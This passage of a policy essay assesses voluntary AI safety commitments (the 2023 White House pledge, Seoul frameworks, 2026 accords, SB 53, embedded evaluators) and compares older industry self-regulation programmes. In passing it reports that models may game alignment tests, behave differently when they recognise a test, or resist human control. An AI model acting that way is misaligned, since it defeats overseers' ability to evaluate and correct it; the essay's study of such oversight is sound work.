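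Those two gaps are nearly the same finding, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI and Google but scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early improves conduct.

The timing makes it even harder to separate the pledge's effect from the Forum's. IAPP reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum less than a week after signing the pledge. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The four founders averaged 78%, against 67% for the two later members. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, or the companies that already cared most about safety may have been the first to join.

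The Forum could plausibly have improved its members' conduct, since it publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments like these. But Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed, so their results can't show that any company changed. Forum members also develop some of the most capable models and publish long documents about them, which earn points. Studies of older voluntary programmes that followed both members and non-members over time can better separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't.

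Part of the gap between members and non-members is also circular. For Amazon, Anthropic and Google, the scorers cited Forum membership as evidence on two questions: whether the company shares information with other companies, and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. Removing both questions for all 16 companies shrinks the gap from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it has some other cause.

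Some of the evidence is older than the pledge. The scorers' search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children on the basis of a 2019 source about a task force on child abuse material. That work may well be valuable, but a 2023 promise cannot have caused it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed anything because of it.

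### Why the study has two averages for model weights

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that companies averaged 17% for model-weight security and that 11 scored zero, but they give the average as 22.9% in their results. The released scores explain the difference.

| Question | Companies with the point |
|---|---|
| Does the company keep weights in a secure environment? | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir |
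| Does it have a programme for detecting insider threats? | Anthropic, Palantir |
| Does it limit access to staff who need it? | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir |

That makes 11 points out of a possible 48, or 22.9%. Three of those points went to Palantir by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it did not develop frontier models. With Palantir at zero, the total is 8 of 48, or 16.7%. The abstract lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, so its 17% figure almost certainly comes from this earlier or alternative count.

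Neither treatment makes much sense for Palantir, because the question does not apply to it. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45 points, or 17.8%, and ten of the remaining 15 companies score zero. The headline figure of 17% is therefore close to the best estimate, and 22.9% is too high.

The choice matters more for Palantir itself, whose overall score is 37% in the text and 47% in the grid of released scores. Scale AI also gets a point in the grid for sharing information with other companies, but not in its detailed table. Correcting both would lower the overall average by less than one percentage point. Anyone quoting a single company's score should still read the reasons behind it first.

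Even a corrected average treats very different companies alike. Meta, IBM and Stability AI publicly release the weights of many of their models, and the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. A score of zero is therefore less alarming for them than for a company that keeps all its models closed, although they also have unreleased models to protect.

### Points for joining, and for making no pictures

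The scorers gave all 16 companies a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium because the companies had pledged to "establish or join a forum or mechanism". A company could therefore implement that part of the pledge by endorsing another initiative. Since all 16 passed, the question doesn't help compare them.

Companies also earned other points for membership, though not always consistently. IBM and Salesforce got credit for sharing information with other companies because they belonged to the AI Alliance. Adobe belonged to C2PA but did not get that point, because the scorers found no sign that C2PA members shared anything beyond public information. At least 24 of the 256 points awarded, or about 9%, came from membership in the consortium, the AI Alliance or, for the three companies described above, the Forum.

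The 92% average for provenance is misleading for another reason. Only eight of the companies made models that produce audio or images. The other eight had nothing to label but got full marks, which accounts for 32 of the 59 points awarded. The eight companies with something to label averaged about 84%. That is still the best result for any commitment, but it is based on companies' own documents, and later tests on real platforms found that many labels never reached users.

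Default points can greatly change a company's score. Seven of Palantir's 14 points came from questions that did not apply to it. If the scorers had excluded those questions from the total, Palantir would have had 7 of 23 points, or 30%, instead of 47%.

Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it did something else that undermined that step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Yet the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

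They chose this rule so that every company faced the same minimum standard, and the Meta example shows why a stricter rule would be hard to apply. Encryption also protects users' privacy, which the same commitment asks companies to advance, and Meta got the privacy point as well. The pledge gives no guidance for when the two goals conflict, so a scorer who subtracted points for encryption would be enforcing a personal view of the trade-off. But under this rule, a company can earn full marks for a partnership while the problem it is meant to address gets worse.

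### When a zero means silence

A zero in this study means only that the scorers did not find enough public evidence. Apple, for example, wrote that its staff and outsiders had red-teamed its models, but it got no points because it gave too little detail. IBM sells security services to other companies but did not clearly disclose whether it used the same practices to protect its own Granite models.

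The effect is clearest in the scores for outside red-teaming. Salesforce got a zero despite running two exercises with outsiders, because the scorers could not tell how well organised the exercises were. Cohere got the point for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which other companies also joined. Salesforce may have done more testing than Cohere, but outsiders could learn less about it.

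Model-weight security is the hardest commitment to score from public evidence, because companies have a good reason not to disclose the details. Google got zeros for its security environment and its detection of insider threats. A company of Google's size is unlikely to have neither, so the zeros probably reflect what it published about its Gemini models.

A zero should worry an outsider more if well-protected companies usually disclose their practices. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 companies guard their weights well, 24 of those 80 say so, and the other 20 make no false claims. Of the 76 silent companies, 56 guard their weights well, so silence lowers the estimate for a company only from 80% to 74%. If 72 of the 80 disclosed their practices instead, only 8 of the 28 silent companies would be well protected, and the estimate would drop to 29%.

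A zero can therefore mean different things for different commitments. A company that wants strangers to report flaws usually has to tell them about its reward programme, so a zero for third-party reporting is fairly strong evidence that the programme was missing or small. Cohere was an exception, with an invitation-only programme that the scorers found too little information to judge. A zero for model-weight security is weaker evidence.

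### A private audit with a public verdict

Wang and colleagues want companies to publish regular reports on what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. Such a page makes claims easier to find, but readers still need to check them. The researchers sometimes disagreed with other companies' accounts of what they had done. Meta, for instance, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond public disclosure.

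A company could instead let an auditor inspect its secret practices privately and publish only the verdict. This approach would suit the three questions about model weights. An auditor could examine the systems that store the weights, compare the access list with people's jobs, and test whether the insider-threat programme detects a staged theft. The public would see three answers, the date, the models covered and the auditor's name. An attacker would learn little about a company that passed.

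Publishing a failed audit would be more sensitive, since it might reveal a weakness. The auditor could give the company a set period to fix the problem before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. Publication would have to be automatic after that. If companies could suppress bad verdicts, outsiders would again be unable to tell a failure from a pass that was kept private.

The auditor's independence also matters, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour a lenient one. A shared standard would limit this problem, particularly if a second auditor could repeat some of the checks and compare the results.

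Six AI companies made a partly similar agreement in September 2026. Their chief executives accepted voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, at a meeting with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism and Trump had called the agreement "morally binding".

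The accord had no dates at first. In December, the companies agreed to five deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Nothing, unless the auditor announces it |
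| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap appeared, and what it contains |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying | Little, and "aim" leaves room for delay |

These commitments are more specific than most of the 2023 text, and critics will know when to ask whether companies have met them. But only the roadmap has to be public. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm on 30 December and never show anyone the findings. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step towards self-regulation but argues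 that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### A review whose rules are secret

The US government introduced a separate pre-release review in 2026. It differs from the 2023 commitments in almost the opposite way to the accord, because somebody checks the models but the public can't read the rules. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Trump ordered the review on 2 June and that a White House official said in August the framework was complete. The official would not say what it contained or who had seen it.

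Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies can take part voluntarily and that the framework was expected to set rules for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The tests of models' hacking abilities are classified, and only participating companies would learn the framework's details. Forlini (2026) reported the same plan for secrecy in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

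| | 2023 commitments | 2026 pre-release review | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the rules? | Yes | No | Its main points |
| Who checks? | Nobody has that job | The federal government | Auditors hired by the companies |
| What must companies or the government publish? | Reports on models, under one of the eight commitments | Nothing known | A roadmap for safety controls |
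| Is there a penalty? | None in the text | None known, but the government has used other powers | None announced |

The review could still do more for safety than the 2023 pledge. A government tester with early access can find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model, and the company doesn't have to explain its weaknesses to rivals. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

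Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that CSET analyst Jessica Ji described the arrangement as a "soft compliance system", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. 高 also reports that in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline. If Ji is right, participation is weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because an unwilling company would probably take part too.

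The review also covers only closed models, according to the same article, so it would not test the open-weight models that NVIDIA's alliance promotes.

Secrecy about the tests does not explain why the rest of the framework is hidden. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know which companies were covered, what criteria the government used or which "trusted partners" would get early access to models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, similarly objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". These critics come from different political traditions, so their shared complaint is harder to attribute to a general preference for more or less regulation.

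According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, companies left out of the August briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the rules. Yicai reported that five Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain its standards for judging models.

The government could publish the list of participating companies, the number of models it had reviewed and whether any developer had delayed a release as a result, without revealing any test questions. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while they put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Customers may therefore not learn whether a developer passed or failed a federal test unless the company tells them.

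## The Seoul commitments: a promised document, its deadline and later conduct

The White House pledge of 2023 set no deadlines, so critics could rarely say a company was late. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised the UK and South Korean governments that they would publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most capable models before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

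### What a framework had to contain

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists eight numbered commitments. Each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how it chose them, how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model crosses one. "In the extreme", it commits not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds.

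Companies must also tell the public how they are carrying this out. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and they make that judgement themselves. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. The text doesn't specify who decides whether a framework is good enough, and it contains no penalty.

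Observers already had reason to be sceptical. At the previous summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Who published, and when

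METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a list of the published frameworks. The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with the companies' own publication dates. It includes four companies that joined after the summit.

| Signatory | First framework | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Older than the pledge; since revised to version 3.4 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Older than the pledge; rewritten in April 2025 |
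| Google | May 2024 | Came out days before the Seoul summit; third version in September 2025 |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Met the deadline |
| Magic (joined later) | July 2024 | Met the deadline |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Published around the time of the Paris summit |
| xAI | February 2025 | Draft only; final version in August 2025 |
| NVIDIA (joined later) | By March 2025 | Published |
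| IBM | None | Summarised its existing practices |
| Samsung | None for severe risks | Published a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None found | |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined later) | None found | |

Ten of the original sixteen companies and two of the four later ones had therefore published something that METR counted as a framework. The total was still twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025), ten months after the deadline.

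The publication dates are also evidence of what the pledge changed. Three companies already had detailed policies before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the pledge did not cause those. Of the other thirteen original signatories, seven published a framework, six of them in the month of the Paris summit. That cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of the six might have written a framework eventually without the pledge, but it almost certainly affected when they did.

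An outsider can use a deadline to check only whether a document exists. xAI's draft was eight pages long and applied to unspecified future models that the company was not yet developing, but it was enough to get xAI onto METR's list. In the draft, xAI promised a revised version within three months, but it took six.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also examined the contents and reached a harsher verdict nine days after the Paris summit opened. It found that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the promise. This is compatible with METR's count, because METR indexed documents and says that listing one does not endorse its substance.

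Stein-Perlman (2024) anticipated the problem in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, written on the day of the announcement. He thought the pledge was "more real than almost all other possible kinds of commitments", but complained that people noticed which companies had a safety plan and paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether anyone followed them.

### Two frameworks compared

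Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* were public by the Paris summit. The table uses the versions that applied then, which for Anthropic was version 2.0 from October 2024.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, which involve cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons |
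| Required tests | A full assessment once a model is four times ahead of the last one tested in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements | Threat modelling and tests with experts, with no numerical trigger |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior decision-makers, whom the framework does not name |
| At the limit | Add stronger safeguards; if that is impossible, restrict the model or pause training | Stop development and restrict access to a small group of experts |

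A breach of Anthropic's version would be easier to identify, which is a point in its favour. A model could pass the fourfold mark without an assessment, or the wrong person could approve a release. But only Anthropic's staff can see effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. An outsider would need a leak or inside access to prove a breach.

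Meta's word "uniquely" weakens its threshold. If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, Meta's model no longer enables the attack uniquely, so one careless company could loosen the limit on the next. But Meta's instruction to stop development is more direct than Anthropic's, which first lets the company look for substitute safeguards.

Meta defended its reliance on judgement by arguing that the science of testing models was not robust enough to produce definitive numbers. This argument suited a company that didn't want a pass mark, but independent researchers have said much the same. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She added that a model may do well on an alignment test because it learned to game the test during training.

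### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its safety framework before the Seoul commitments called for one, but later drew criticism over how it released a model. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. A short card followed about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that experts found the card sparse and that it did not mention the framework.

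Google answered that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model's safety and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, sixty UK politicians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

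The politicians had a stronger case on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording. The Seoul text requires companies to report models' capabilities publicly and to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, but it sets a deadline only for the framework and doesn't require the report to come out with the model. Still, a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the label "experimental" made no difference to anyone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in those weeks. If the text had required publication on the day of release, Google would have had to publish on time or admit that it was late.

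### Revision: learning or retreat?

Since the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach, revising a framework does not by itself break the commitment. Anthropic has used this freedom most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its policy. The first lasted thirteen months, and four came out between February and May 2026.

Two of the changes drew particular criticism. One was in version 2.2, from May 2025, which narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the original one.

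Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic had previously promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version dropped the unconditional promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had added a related clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

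Anthropic's new text is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model with intolerable risks, which has no exception for competition. The argument for these changes is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but the companies already knew about their competitors when they signed.

In return, however, Anthropic offered regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders would review. Critics can examine a report every few months, whereas the old promise to pause would have been tested only in an emergency. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on AI that automates AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. The promise to publish reports is weaker than the promise to pause, but it led to public criticism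 within three months.

Revisions can also add duties. Google's third version, for example, added harmful manipulation and the risk that a model resists human control. To judge whether a revision reflects learning or a retreat from a commitment, an outsider can compare its date with the release of the next model it affects, and see whether the new text replaces what it removed with anything checkable.

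### What changes when a false statement is illegal

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which was voluntary under the Seoul text.

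The law also bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the cost of a lawsuit and the documents it might expose are probably a bigger deterrent than the fine.

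Under SB 53, careful and careless companies both have to publish a framework, so publishing one no longer distinguishes them. The contents are more informative than before, because a company now takes a legal risk by writing something it knows is false, such as "we test every model before staff use it internally". Previously, it risked little. The legal risk also gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", so a framework that becomes vaguer after January 2026 isn't necessarily a sign of worse conduct.

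In February 2026, Fortune reported an early allegation under SB 53, in which the watchdog The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this model could not do. The complaint is not a legal finding, but it shows that under SB 53 a vague sentence in a voluntary document can now decide whether a company broke the law.

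No equivalent federal law exists, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its general powers against deceptive claims. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

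A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not establish that either company deceived anyone. It is also undecided whether a safety framework, which few customers read, counts as a claim that could mislead consumers. If the FTC decides it does, a company that signed nothing in Seoul could still be liable for its safety promises.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

A false statement is risky only if someone can discover that it is false, and the companies hold most of the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within days.

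Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such access adds. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its public release, when its developer might already have been using it internally for months. A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, and some risks depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring software covers every use of a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that final testing could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo offers embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

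Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its partners. The table compares three of the arrangements.

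| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Described as employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
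| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research also can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip but also gives it some control over the kind of evidence that would best reveal a gap between policy and practice.

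Altman's phrase was specific enough for critics to compare with the result. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but for now OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised.

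In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under Anthropic's arrangement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it examined was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator working only for Anthropic's publicity would have had little reason to publish the second finding.

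The public could see much less of the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an earlier METR review, carried out under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing. The new terms are better for outsiders, even though they led to far more redaction. The earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it contained fewer secrets to remove. Counting redactions would therefore make the more independent arrangement look worse.

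Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's November reviews, which came after Gyges wrote, weaken the charge that it would go easy on Anthropic. They do not weaken his point about authority, since METR can publish a warning but cannot make the company act on it.

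Funding is also unsettled. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than a nonprofit if its findings deter customers.

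Redaction also raises the question of who else may see the evidence. On 4 December, Byrne (2026), who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic after it had declined to give him METR's full report. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Under the Seoul text, companies should share what they can't publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Anthropic's home government is that of the US, so the company can argue that it has no duty to share the report with a British committee, but it would be harder to argue that a parliament of one of the two countries that received the promise is not a trusted actor.

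## Older voluntary programmes: whether joining predicted better conduct

The promises AI companies made in Washington and Seoul are too recent to show whether signatories go on to behave better than other companies. Chemical manufacturers, electric utilities and multinationals joined comparable programmes between 1989 and 2000, and researchers have followed members and non-members for years. In the three programmes below, members as a group did no better than non-members on the main measures that were expensive to improve.

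### How members can look better when joining changed nothing

Companies choose whether to join a programme, so members and non-members usually differ before it starts. Researchers call this problem selection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of an industry's 100 factories have already ordered cleaner equipment and will cut their emissions by 30% over the next five years. The other 50 will cut theirs by 10%. A voluntary programme then opens and has no effect on any factory's emissions. It attracts 40 of the factories that ordered cleaner equipment, which welcome the publicity, and 10 of the others.

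| | With new equipment (30% cut) | Without it (10% cut) | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 10 | 26% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40 | 14% |

Comparing members with non-members that had similar equipment orders would show no difference in progress. Outsiders rarely know about such plans, so to them the programme seems to have nearly doubled the members' progress. The higher scores of the earliest White House signatories could have a similar explanation.

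Selection can also hide a real benefit. If the dirtiest factories join because they most need a better reputation, members may still pollute more than non-members even after the programme has reduced their pollution.

### Responsible Care: a chemical industry code without penalties

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and favourable opinion of the industry in polls fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

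Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for emissions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing. A board member described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

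King and Lenox could check the results because US law already required all but the smallest factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the association. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and judged it by how far its reported emissions were above or below that prediction.

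The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest. They were also dirtier than their peers. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox dealt with selection by adjusting for differences they could measure, such as size, fame and current emissions. They also ran a version that compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between firms, including unmeasured ones. In that version, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but the test was weak because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They call the finding that members did worse "weakly supported", and are more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress.

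Another of their comparisons is more persuasive because it includes years before the programme began. Until 1990, the association's members and other firms were cutting emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, the other firms' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rose by less than two. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could have advertised large cuts even if the programme had caused none of them.

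These results have weaknesses. Members may have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would make members look dirtier, and King and Lenox could explain only a small part of the variation between firms. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants until 2001, corrected for selection differently and also found that members did worse.

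In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two researchers reached a more favourable result on safety, finding that membership reduced accidents. They looked for something that pushed firms to join but had no other effect on accidents, and chose government pressure over pollution. Firms that joined because of this pressure are a little like firms that joined by lottery, so comparing them with others is fairer. One possible explanation for the result is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people.

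Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident did less harm to the other firms after the industry formed the programme. A company could therefore have a sound business reason to join and pay its dues without intending to pollute less.

### Climate Challenge: the difference between early and late joiners

US electric utilities had a political reason to volunteer. In 1993 President Clinton committed the country to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable limits. The utilities' trade associations and the Department of Energy then agreed on the Climate Challenge, in which each utility set its own target and reported on it every year. Utilities could leave at any time, and the department did not penalise those that missed their targets.

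Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 helped negotiate the programme's rules and joined early, at a ceremony in March 1995. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never joined.

The researchers call a firm's cooperation "substantive" when it joins and improves its environmental performance, and "symbolic" when it joins without improving. The terms resemble implementation and mere endorsement, but they are defined by results. A utility's cooperation would count as symbolic if it tried hard to improve and failed, and as substantive if it switched to a cleaner fuel because that fuel was cheaper.

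To account for selection, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated each utility's chances of joining early, late or not at all from factors such as its size, its state's politics and its membership of the trade association. They then tested whether these estimated chances, rather than actual membership, were associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. This should remove the influence of private plans that led a utility both to join and to cut emissions.

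Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. Early joiners did significantly better, and late joiners were no different from utilities that stayed out.

Early joiners were under more pressure from the start. Their states' members of Congress voted for environmental laws more often, and they were more likely to be among the largest sellers in their state. They had also invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined. Late joiners may have signed mainly to avoid criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group named Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

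The finding about early joiners has two weaknesses. The analysis compares utilities' emission rates from 1996 to 2000 but leaves out their rates before the programme, so the early joiners may have been cleaner already. The method is also valid only if a state's politics affected emissions solely by influencing whether utilities joined, but a utility facing hostile legislators might have cut emissions anyway.

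A customer who wants a cleaner supplier can use the joining date as a clue even if joining changed nothing. This study is much less useful to a government considering a voluntary programme instead of a law, because the government needs to know whether joining caused the improvement.

### The UN Global Compact: cheap improvements and costly ones

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to promote principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and added one on corruption in 2004. A company joined by sending a letter from its chief executive. It then had to report its progress every year, but nobody verified the reports. At first, the Compact removed a company only after it had gone four years without filing one.

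Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, said he deliberately kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. This is reasonable, since a programme that admitted only good companies would have little to improve. If he was right, companies should get better after they join, which can be tested.

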